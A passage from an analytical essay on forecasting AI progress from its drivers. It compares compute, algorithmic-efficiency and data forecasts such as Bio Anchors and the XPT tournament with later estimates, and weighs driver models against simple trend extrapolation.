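5. Turn that compute forecast into a score, using a relation fitted only to data from before the cut-off. Include a separate yearly gain from algorithms and data, also estimated before the cut-off.
6. Repeat step 5 with the true size of the largest run. The difference between the two forecasts is the effect of misjudging compute.
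7. Make a third forecast from release date alone and a fourth that assumes no change, and score all four against the same results.

The true figure in step 6 should be the compute of the largest run known by the target date, not that of the best-scoring model. Using the best-scoring model's compute gives the method information about which model won. GPT-5 and Grok 4 show that the best-scoring model's compute can be very different from that of the largest run.

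Suppose an analyst expects compute to grow fivefold a year for two years, but it grows only 2.5-fold a year. With the average Llama slope of 0.168 and a yearly gain of 0.297 from algorithms and data, the analyst forecasts a capability rise of 1.13 units. Using the true compute gives 0.90, and extending the past trend of 0.55 units a year gives 1.10. If capability then rises by exactly 1 unit, the errors are +0.13 with the forecast compute, −0.10 with the true compute and +0.10 with the trend. The capability forecast is only slightly worse than the trend even though the compute forecast was badly wrong, and using the true compute is no better than the trend. A single cut-off can't show whether this result came from the formula or from luck.

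Data are scarce. Costa's audit has no compute figures for most closed systems, so the first version of the test would probably have to use open-weight models. Even a complete record from 2020 to 2026 contains only three separate two-year periods, and overlapping periods add little new evidence.

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by publishing dated forecasts of both compute and capability now. Nobody could then revise the inputs or choose the formula after seeing the outcome. Developers would still have to disclose their training compute, perhaps a year or two after release. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether an error in the capability forecast came from the compute forecast or from the assumed relation between compute and capability.

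## Forecasting compute, algorithmic efficiency and data themselves

Forecasters have published predictions of AI's drivers for long enough that later events now allow a check on some of them.

### The parts of compute growth

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year. Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Over five years, the older rate multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the newer one by about 3,000, so a forecaster who extended the 2018 trend would have overestimated compute by a factor of about 65.

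Rose Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, covers forecasts of these drivers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held in 2022. One team there noted that the 2018 trend implied spending of about $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, according to a second comparison by Hadshar. That was more than even the biggest companies' total budgets, so the trend had to break. Splitting compute into parts makes this kind of check easier:

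training compute = value of the developer's chips × chip performance per dollar × share of the chips used for the run × length of the run

The formula assumes that chips always run at the same fraction of their rated speed. The growth rates of the four parts multiply. If spending on chips grows 2.5-fold a year, performance per dollar 1.3-fold, run length 1.25-fold and the share 1.2-fold, training compute grows about 4.9-fold a year. If run length and the share stop growing, the rate falls to 3.25-fold, even though spending grows just as fast.

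Spending leaves the most evidence in advance, because companies announce budgets, sign contracts for chips and power, and take years to build data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI scaling* lists an analysis that follows single-site capacity through 2028. Spending also has limits that a trend line leaves out. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, faster growth in spending depends on reserves and outside investors.

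Chip performance per dollar changes more slowly, improving by about 30% a year according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The length of training runs is also fairly predictable, since Epoch AI expects it to level off around 2027 at about nine months.

The share of chips that goes to one model is the hardest part to forecast, because managers can change it at short notice. At all three companies that Epoch AI compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for less than half of spending on research compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading developer would shift compute away from pre-training, with 35% going to research experiments and 20% to generating synthetic data. Those figures are judgements about company strategy, based on little historical data.

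### Total compute and the compute of one model

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, its main model of 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, its predecessor, even though the company's total compute grew that year. Its data centres went from the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. Its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

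Each earlier GPT generation used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. At that pace, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, as the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so the old trend overestimated GPT-5's compute by at least a factor of two.

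Epoch AI attributes the drop to new methods for training models to reason. These let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, although the size of the reduction varies by benchmark. Applying the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and better training data, and OpenAI had little time because of competition. Even perfect knowledge of OpenAI's chip supply would not have been enough to predict its decision to use less compute.

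The forecaster also has to specify which model's compute to predict. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute of the largest models grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold in total, but most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Using the 56-fold figure to predict the best model's score would therefore usually overstate that model's compute more than 18-fold.

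Available computing capacity sets only a loose upper limit on the size of a training run. Anthropic's site with Amazon at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, the site could complete a run of 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than a twentieth of that computation, and a developer may well choose the smaller run. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 could therefore prove too high if many developers keep their runs small.

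Suppose a forecaster typically misjudges a developer's total compute by a factor of 1.5 and the share given to one model by a factor of 3. If the two errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, and the forecast of that model's compute is typically wrong by a factor of 3.2. Knowing the total exactly would reduce this only to 3.

The world's total compute grows more steadily than any one company's, because chips stay in use for years and one developer's change of plans hardly affects the total. The computing power of Nvidia's installed chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. New capacity from all chipmakers has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But Epoch AI finds growth of roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so even the world total can jump.

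The world's total AI compute also limits how fast the largest developers can expand theirs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, they would need all of it after 5.6 years. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it after 3.4 years. Their growth must therefore slow towards the world's rate by about 2029–2031, and probably sooner, because other users will keep some of the chips.

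One drawback of using total compute as a driver is that outsiders can't measure it precisely for every developer. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Total compute is also less informative about any particular model. Switching from one model's compute to the developer's total gives forecasters a more predictable input, but they have to estimate a new relation between that input and capability.

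### Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, known as Bio Anchors, used comparisons such as the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, separately forecast growth in spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when developers could afford that much compute. Her median date was 2050.

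Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at the report. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's later version with Epoch AI's estimates. The table combines the post's figures with those in Hadshar's comparison. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| Input | Forecast | Later estimate |
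| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest run by 2025 | $1 billion | About $500 million (Grok 4) |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.32-fold a year | About 1.3-fold |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Grew |
| Physical compute | About 2.8-fold a year | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold a year | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 for physical compute is the forecast for effective compute divided by the forecast for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about 77% of the shortfall in effective compute, and physical compute accounts for the other 23%. Leaving out run length probably explains much of the physical compute portion.

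These errors multiply, so after five years the forecast of effective compute was about 230 times too low. Physical compute accounted for a factor of 3.5 and efficiency for a factor of 65.

An error in a driver's starting level distorts a forecast less, because the resulting shift in dates doesn't grow with time. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in its level shifts a forecast by 1.8 years. By 2022, Cotra had raised her estimate of the operations a dollar would buy in 2025 nearly tenfold. Hadshar lists Cotra's reasons: newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and developers used about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third.

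Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Tom Brown of six image-recognition models. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved every 16 months, which is a 1.68-fold efficiency gain each year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in her efficiency forecast, and the image-recognition figure accounts for the other 70%.

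Astral Codex Ten explains that matching AlexNet had become easy, with few savings left to find, while frontier AI still had many. This is plausible, but the explanation came after the result was known. In 2020 a forecaster could also have argued, as Cotra did, that narrow benchmarks exaggerate progress.

The "later estimate" of efficiency, threefold a year, is much less certain than the one for chips. It is close to the central result of the 2024 study of text prediction, but Whitfill's rough correction for selection bias would reduce that result to about 13% a year, below Cotra's 30%. The Llama-based method gives sixfold a year, which would make Cotra's error larger. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's recent progress supports a fast rate, so Cotra's estimate was probably too low, but the 77% share depends on an efficiency estimate that researchers still dispute.

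The input errors explain only part of the change in the model's date. When Crox updated Davidson's version, the predicted date for full automation of the economy moved from about 2040 to 2030. The new growth rates alone moved it to late 2034, but Crox had also changed the assumption about how much research AI could already automate.

Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as today's median. In a critique that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says this was partly because the model used single fixed values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency, instead of a range of possible growth rates, which would have spread out the dates.

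### What the forecasting tournament predicted

The XPT brought together 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts, and finished in October 2022. In one question, they forecast how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. By 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run had cost $60 million, and Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025. Cotra's $1 billion was too high by a factor of two, but closer than the XPT forecasts made two years later.

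The longer-range answers were less accurate. Hadshar infers from the superforecasters' medians that they expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years. At that rate, it would reach about $300 million in 2050, less than Grok 4 cost in 2025.

Hadshar compares the growth rates with the range Epoch AI had extrapolated from past data. Superforecasters expected growth of 6–11% a year and experts 6–20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91%. Even 91% was too low, since growth at that rate from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025 would have raised $60 million only to about $270 million. The two cost estimates may not count exactly the same things, but extending the trend clearly came closer than the tournament forecasts did.

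The teams' written reasons show where they went wrong. Some noted that training costs seemed stuck around $10 million and that technology companies were cutting budgets. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce spending, but developers used the savings to train larger or better models and also spent more. The failure of the 2018 trend may also have made forecasters too cautious. One team pointed out that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, whereas the trend implied $0.2–1.5 billion for the largest run of 2021.

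Forecasts of capability erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, neither individual forecasters nor the group median beat a simple extension of the trend. The institute cautions that many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which favours simple methods.

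The best first forecast is therefore that compute will keep growing at its recent rate, provided that budgets, chip supply and run length allow it. Continuing the trend that Amodei and Hernandez found would have exceeded available budgets. The 2022 trend was still affordable, because the largest technology companies could easily pay for runs many times more expensive than GPT-3's.

### Algorithmic efficiency

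Forecasts of algorithmic efficiency mostly extend its past growth, so uncertainty about that growth makes the forecasts uncertain too. Anson Ho's 80% interval for the growth rate is twofold to 50-fold a year. If the rate stays constant, efficiency would increase between eightfold and 125,000-fold over three years.

The problem is smaller when forecasting capability, because high estimates of efficiency growth go with low estimates of compute's effect. The yearly capability gain credited to algorithms and data therefore ranges only from 0.26 to 0.40 units across the three Llama families. Forecasting that gain directly is better than forecasting efficiency and converting it, provided the forecaster takes compute's effect from the same family.

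Algorithmic efficiency also improves in jumps. If it normally triples each year, the tenfold saving in pre-training compute from reasoning methods equals about two years of ordinary progress. A trend line spreads such discoveries evenly over time and doesn't show when the next one will come. Staff at the company that makes one may know of it months before outsiders do.

A forecaster can improve on extending the trend by using forecasts of the inputs to research. Greenblatt's formula calculates the pace of progress from forecasts of research labour and research compute. If the number of researchers grows 50% a year and research compute grows fourfold a year, the pace rises 2.3-fold each year. If compute grows only 2.5-fold and researcher growth stays at 50%, the pace rises 1.9-fold. If compute still grows fourfold but the number of researchers grows only 10%, the pace rises 2-fold.

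Such large accelerations are a reason for caution, because research inputs have grown fast for years without the pace of progress doubling every year. The formula has no term for ideas becoming harder to find, which could offset much of the extra effort. A forecaster can estimate that effect only from past efficiency growth, which nobody has measured well. The inputs are more useful as a warning that progress may speed up or slow down than as a way to predict an exact rate.

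The number of researchers is the steadiest of these inputs, since companies take time to hire and train people. Experimental compute depends on the same chip supply as training runs, and a forecaster can project it from company spending. But if spending is lower than projected, efficiency and training compute will both tend to be lower too, so the two forecasts can be wrong at the same time.

AI assistance is changing too fast to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled roughly every month. A year at that pace would multiply it by about 4,000. Usage valued at list prices also doesn't measure how much the agents contribute to research. METR and Tadepalli already disagree about AI's share of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

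The tournament also shows that a lasting measure is hard to find, and a forecast of a driver can't be scored if nobody keeps measuring that driver. The tournament's efficiency question asked about the compute needed to match AlexNet, and superforecasters expected that requirement to halve every 1.6 years. Hadshar's comparison quotes one team saying that the public page for new results had received no submissions.

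### Data

The best-known forecasts of data supply concern text written by people. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that language models would probably exhaust high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and now expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. By then researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models as well as curated collections, and that a model could learn from the same text several times with little loss of benefit.

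The date when developers run out of text depends on both the stock of text and how fast their use of it grows. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In balanced training, the number of tokens rises with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, tokens grow 2.24-fold. At that rate, developers would go from 15 trillion tokens to a stock of 300 trillion in 3.7 years, around 2028. A stock of 100 trillion would bring the date forward by 1.4 years, and one of 1,000 trillion would delay it by 1.5. Slower compute growth would change the date more. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the 300 trillion tokens would last 6.5 years, so a forecast of when text runs out depends largely on the forecast of compute.

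If developers over-train models on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, a run with the same compute needs 2.24 times as many tokens, and the text runs out a year earlier.

A correct forecast of a data shortage can still lead to a wrong forecast of compute. One XPT team argued that limited text would keep models small, so GPT-4 would be only slightly larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from early 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its training compute was about 36 times Chinchilla's, according to outside estimates.

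High-quality text was forecast to run out by the end of 2025, and that date has passed without a visible slowdown in AI progress. The forecast of text use could still be right, because the leading developers may have used up the best text and replaced it with other data. They don't publish what they train on, so outsiders can't check.

Synthetic data and reinforcement learning have made the stock of human text less useful as a predictor of AI progress. A developer can use compute to generate more training material, or pay for new practice environments. In 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, though the need to build environments was one of the limits. It did not expect such growth to last much more than a year.

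Data supply thus now depends partly on spending, which helps a forecaster who can predict budgets. But a model may learn far more from a thousand realistic software projects than from a thousand easy arithmetic problems, even though the number of tasks is the same.

### Ranking the drivers by forecastability

The table compares a low and a high path for each driver. The ranges come from different kinds of estimates, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

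| Driver | Low and high yearly growth | High path ÷ low path after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.18- and 1.32-fold | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| World AI compute | 2- and 3-fold | 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Compute of the largest run | 2.5- and 5-fold | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Compute of the best-performing model | 1.55- and 5-fold | 3.2 | 33 | 350 |
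| Stock of usable public text | Little change, but the stock is uncertain tenfold | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2- and 50-fold | 25 | 16,000 | 10 million |
| Data quality, including synthetic data | No common unit | – | – | – |

The range for chips runs from the XPT superforecasters' expectation to Cotra's. The range for world compute is Epoch AI's rough estimate of what continued growth in spending would buy. The low rate for the best-performing model comes from the threefold limit on most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4.

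The table ranks these quantities by how easy they are to forecast one year ahead. The number of chips in use is easier to forecast than the size of a developer's next run, because most of the chips that will be running in a year are already in use, on order or in production, while the developer can still change the size of the run. At three years, the stock of public text becomes easier to forecast than the compute of the best-performing model, because the stock hardly changes while uncertainty about that model's compute compounds. At five years, the stock is also easier to forecast than the compute of the largest run.

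World compute is still among the easiest inputs to forecast five years ahead, but the forecast is less certain than its past record suggests. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and companies can't keep raising it by 70% a year indefinitely unless AI greatly enlarges the economy. A forecaster should therefore give the lower growth rates more weight in a five-year forecast than in a one-year forecast.

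Algorithmic efficiency ranks low at every horizon. The table overstates this weakness for capability forecasts, where errors in efficiency and in compute's effect partly cancel. Data quality ranks last because a forecaster would first have to find a way to measure it.

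## Adding up the errors and comparing a driver model with a simple trend

A forecaster who uses compute to predict capability can be wrong about how compute relates to capability and about how much compute there will be. A conditional backtest measures the first error. In a linear model, the two errors add.

Suppose the forecaster predicts that capability will rise by a + k × x over some period. Here x is the growth of log compute, k is its estimated effect, and a is the expected gain from everything else. Nobody knows x in advance, so the forecaster has to use a guess, x̂. If an error is positive when the forecast is too high, then

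conditional error = (a + k × x) − actual gain

unconditional error = (a + k × x̂) − actual gain

and subtracting one from the other gives

unconditional error = conditional error + k × (x̂ − x)

The last term is k, the estimated effect of the driver, times the error in forecasting the driver. The equation holds exactly for every forecast from a linear model, whatever caused the errors. Any error in k appears in the conditional error. In the earlier example, where a forecaster expected compute to grow fivefold a year but it grew only 2.5-fold, the conditional error was −0.10 and the error in forecasting compute added 0.23, for a total of +0.13.

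A bad prediction of a driver adds little error to the capability forecast if the driver has a small effect. With the k of 0.168 from Ho and colleagues, overestimating compute by a factor of two raises the capability forecast by only 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the usual pace.

### When the two errors cancel

To compare methods over many forecasts, an analyst squares the errors and averages them. Write c for the conditional error and d for k × (x̂ − x). Then

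mean squared unconditional error = mean of c² + mean of d² + 2 × mean of (c × d)

The mean of c² measures how large the relation's errors are when the forecaster has the true compute figures. The mean of d² measures how much error the compute forecasts add by themselves. The last term depends on whether the two errors tend to go in the same direction. The mean of c × d equals their covariance plus the product of their averages, so two persistent biases in the same direction increase the total error.

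This term can be large. Suppose c is typically 0.15 and d is typically 0.20. If they are uncorrelated, the RMSE of the whole forecast is 0.25. With a correlation of 0.8 it rises to 0.33, and with a correlation of −0.8 it falls to 0.12. In that last case, bad compute forecasts produce a smaller error than the true compute figures would, which is 0.15.

The errors tend to cancel when a better method lets a developer use less compute, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. The forecaster then overestimates compute but underestimates what each operation achieves. The errors add up when a shortage of money or chips cuts both the training runs and the experiments that lead to better methods. Nobody appears to have measured the covariance of these errors for AI, because that would take a long series of dated forecasts of both compute and capability.

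The identity also doesn't explain why the conditional part went wrong. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, divide the error of a similar model into 19 parts, including shifts in the parameters, a wrongly specified model, estimation error, mismeasured starting values and errors in forecasting the driver. They conclude that tracing a failure to its source must be nearly impossible. Comparing forecasts that use actual compute with forecasts that use predicted compute separates the errors in the driver forecast from the rest, but leaves most of the others mixed together.

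### Forecasting the driver from its own trend

The simplest way to forecast compute is to extend its past growth. Suppose log compute has grown by r a year on average and capability by g, and let a now be the yearly gain from everything else. If an analyst regresses yearly capability gains on yearly compute growth, the fitted line passes through the two averages, so a + k × r = g. Over t years the driver model then forecasts

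t × (a + k × r) = t × g

which is the plain trend extrapolation. The effect of compute, k, has dropped out. Compute may explain nearly all of past progress or almost none of it, and the forecast will be the same.

In practice the two forecasts differ slightly because analysts estimate the parts from different samples. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the figures from Ho and colleagues give 0.297 + 0.168 × 1.50 = 0.55 units a year, the same as the trend they measured directly. With Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth, the sum is 0.57.

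A driver can therefore improve a business-as-usual forecast only if the forecaster knows something about it that its own past doesn't show. Let u be the amount by which the forecaster moves the forecast of log compute away from its trend. Then

driver-model forecast = trend forecast + k × u

Chip orders, company budgets and data centres under construction can all be used to estimate u. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, reached the computing power of 2 million H100s, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose only about 65%, so extrapolating unit sales would have missed part of the increase. But most forecasters already expected shipments to grow, and u should include only the part they didn't expect. One supplier's shipments are also weak evidence of the size of one developer's next training run.

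Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 as their outside information, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after that. A company's plan is better evidence about its future compute than a trend line fitted to its past compute, although the company can change the plan.

Such information doesn't have to be very accurate. Hendry and Mizon study a system whose variables fluctuate around stable averages, which fits AI if the variables are yearly growth rates. They show that when the driver's average stays the same, forecasting the driver removes none of the systematic error that would come from leaving it out. When the average shifts, the driver forecast reduces that error if it is closer to the new average than the old average is. Suppose compute growth falls from 4.5-fold to twofold a year and nothing else changes. Any forecast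 below 4.5-fold then reduces the systematic error, unless it implies that compute will shrink by more than about 11% a year. The forecast only has to get the direction of the shift right without overshooting too far, although its random errors still add to the RMSE.

### A two-year example

The condition that nothing else changes matters a lot. Suppose a forecaster assumes compute will keep growing 4.5-fold a year and expects capability to rise by 1.10 units over two years, but compute only doubles each year. Given the actual compute growth, the same model would have forecast a rise of 0.83 units. The table gives three invented futures that differ only in what happens to algorithms and data.

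| Invented future | Actual gain | Error with true compute | Added by the compute forecast | Error of the original forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic gains keep their pace | 0.83 | 0 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Faster algorithmic gains make up the shortfall | 1.10 | −0.27 | +0.27 | 0 |
| Algorithmic gains slow in proportion to compute growth | 0.51 | +0.32 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, knowing compute removes an error of 0.27 units, which is about six months of progress, or a factor of 2.7 in time horizon on the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted. If faster algorithmic gains make up the shortfall, the trend is exactly right and knowing compute introduces an error of the same size. If algorithmic gains slow too, knowing compute removes a little less than half of the error.

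The slowest of these futures follows the formula of Whitfill and colleagues:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means growth of the logarithm. The formula comes from a model in which spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute slows algorithmic progress too. A chip shortage could have roughly this effect, while the discovery of a cheaper training method would be closer to the scenario in which algorithms make up for the shortfall in compute.

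To make up the whole shortfall, algorithms and data would have to add 0.43 units a year instead of 0.297. That means efficiency would have to grow about 13-fold a year instead of sixfold, which is fast but well within the range that researchers still dispute. The forecaster does better with the true compute figures than with the trend only if efficiency grows less than about ninefold a year.

The size of the correction is also uncertain. It would be 0.19 units with the k from the Llama 3.1 family and 0.32 with the k from Llama 2. A forecaster who hears of the slowdown but can't tell its cause could reasonably apply half the correction and forecast 0.96. That forecast misses by 0.14 if algorithms keep their pace or make up the shortfall, and by 0.46 if they slow down too.

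### Choosing between the driver model and the trend

After running the backtest with the driver's true values and again with forecast values, an analyst can compare each result with trend extrapolation on the same cases.

| Result | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| The relation fails even with the driver's true values | Use the trend. Check the data and the formula before spending any effort on forecasting the driver. |
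| The relation holds, but nobody can forecast the driver well enough | Use the trend for the main forecast and publish scenarios for several driver paths. Update when developers disclose the driver's value. |
| The relation holds and the driver is forecastable, but the result only ties with the trend | Use the trend, which needs fewer assumptions. Keep the driver model for questions about a change in the driver. |
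| The relation holds, the driver is forecastable, and the result beats the trend | Use the driver model and include the driver's uncertainty in the error range. Keep scoring the trend beside it. |

Sometimes a model does badly with the true driver values but well with forecast ones, because the model's errors and the forecast errors happened to cancel. This counts as a failure unless the analyst has a good reason to expect the errors to keep cancelling.

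If the driver model beats the trend, the analyst should also be able to name the information that made the difference, such as a data centre that companies had announced before the forecast date, because a driver adds nothing when its own forecast merely extends its past. If there is no such information, the better result probably came from a leak of later data or from luck.

A driver model can still be useful when it forecasts only as well as a trend. Lafond and colleagues recommend it when someone can decide how much to produce, even though it barely beat the trend in their backtest. A government can't use a trend over time to predict how a subsidy for solar panels would affect their price. The same would apply to a limit on training compute. But using the driver model to predict the effect of such a limit requires that compute cause the gains. A good forecasting record can't establish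 that, because a driver may predict well just by moving together with the real cause.

Most tests on AI will look like ties because there are so few forecasts. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of forecasting models to find how large a difference must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The table shows how many times larger the worse model's mean squared error must be for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. In the second and third columns of ratios, the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, which makes a difference easier to detect because the shared part of the errors cancels.

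| Number of forecasts | All errors independent | Successive errors correlated at 0.5 | Successive errors correlated at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.18 | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| 20 | 2.16 | 1.52 | 2.04 |
| 40 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.81 |
| 80 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| 160 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.40 |

Realistic improvements are smaller than most of these. Suppose the conditional error is typically 0.2 units, the trend is typically off by a factor of two on compute, and outside information halves that compute error on a logarithmic scale. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the RMSE falls from 0.23 for the trend to 0.21 for the driver model. The trend's mean squared error is then 1.23 times the driver model's. If successive errors had a correlation of 0.5, this difference would just reach significance with 80 forecasts, which would take 20 years at one forecast a quarter.

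Overlapping forecast periods make the comparison harder. A two-year forecast made each quarter shares seven of its eight quarters with the next one, so the required ratio would lie somewhere between the last two columns. With only three separate two-year periods since 2020, an analyst can't choose between the driver model and the trend by counting how often each one forecasts better, and has to rely more on the algebra and the quality of the outside information.

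### The dispute over method

People who build compute-based models usually want to know what would happen if investment dried up or AI took over much of the research, not just to forecast next year slightly better. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an ambitious attempt to answer such questions. In the model, investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and algorithms. Together these determine effective compute, which determines the share of work tasks that AI can automate. Automation raises economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change assumptions, such as the limits on hardware efficiency, and compare the resulting paths of output, investment and automation.

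Unlike a simple trend, *GATE* models why compute growth might speed up or slow down. But in its basic version, a single planner with perfect foresight chooses investment to maximise the value of future consumption. The resulting compute path may be far from what rival companies with limited information will produce. The model also leaves out the availability and quality of data, and it treats algorithmic progress as a single quantity that works equally well at every scale. These simplifications make it better suited to scenarios than to unconditional forecasts.

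Erdil (2025) raises a different objection to trends in the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, but tasks it can't do at all have no trend to extend. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, in which question answering, programming and mathematics don't appear. A forecaster who extended the abilities in that table would have missed most of what mattered by 2025.

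Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that certain amounts of compute and data are enough for human-level ability, given the right algorithm. He assumes that finding this algorithm will take between 10^30 FLOP of total compute, roughly the most that developers could have used so far, and 10^45 FLOP, an upper limit on what evolution used. He treats each of the 15 tenfold steps in that range as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

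The best reply is that the answer depends heavily on a range nobody can check. With an upper limit of 10^35, the same reasoning gives 60% before the halving. The calculation also needs a forecast of cumulative compute, so it still relies on extrapolation. But Erdil is right that forecasters can't use a trend in benchmark scores to predict which new kinds of task AI will learn, and his concession narrows the dispute. For a broad capability index over the next two years, both sides have reason to start from the trend.

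One advantage of trends is that they have few parts that can go wrong. A trend in capability also reflects how developers adjust when one input becomes scarce, so nobody has to model those adjustments. That is why the trend was exactly right in the invented future with faster algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends trends against the slogan that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. The post agrees that no process can grow forever, but argues that this is no reason to expect the curve to bend before AI reaches any particular level.

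A driver model can supply that reason by identifying a limit and estimating when developers will reach it. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about their own extrapolation, which puts the best models at around 4.4 units by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They call it naive because it ignores the drivers, and they note that slower compute growth or AI-assisted research could push progress below or above the trend.

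Joel Becker, who worked with Whitfill on the compute-slowdown paper, describes a complication for both methods in *Straight lines on graphs*. General progress continues at a steady pace, such as a doubling every six months, but companies can direct extra progress towards fields they choose. So far they have concentrated on software engineering and AI research. A trend fitted to coding tasks may therefore change slope when companies shift their attention, even if total compute keeps growing at the same rate.

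The two sides also disagree about how much validation a model needs before anyone should act on it. The critic titotal argued that models like the one behind *AI 2027* lack strong theoretical or empirical support, and that people shouldn't base life decisions on them. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project answers that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a fair reply to anyone forecasting without a model, but a trend line is also a model, and anyone can score it against later results.

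*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* credits compute-based models with forcing their builders to state assumptions that others can examine, but notes that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested the two best-known ones, by Cotra and Davidson. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* shows why such tests are needed. It reports that improvements to the project's model had moved its median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years since April. These improvements changed the project's views more than new evidence did. The model's developers reasonably count this as progress in modelling. But an error range calculated from any one version of such a model leaves out the uncertainty about which version to use, which here was several years.

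## Forecasting when a driver or the trend changes course

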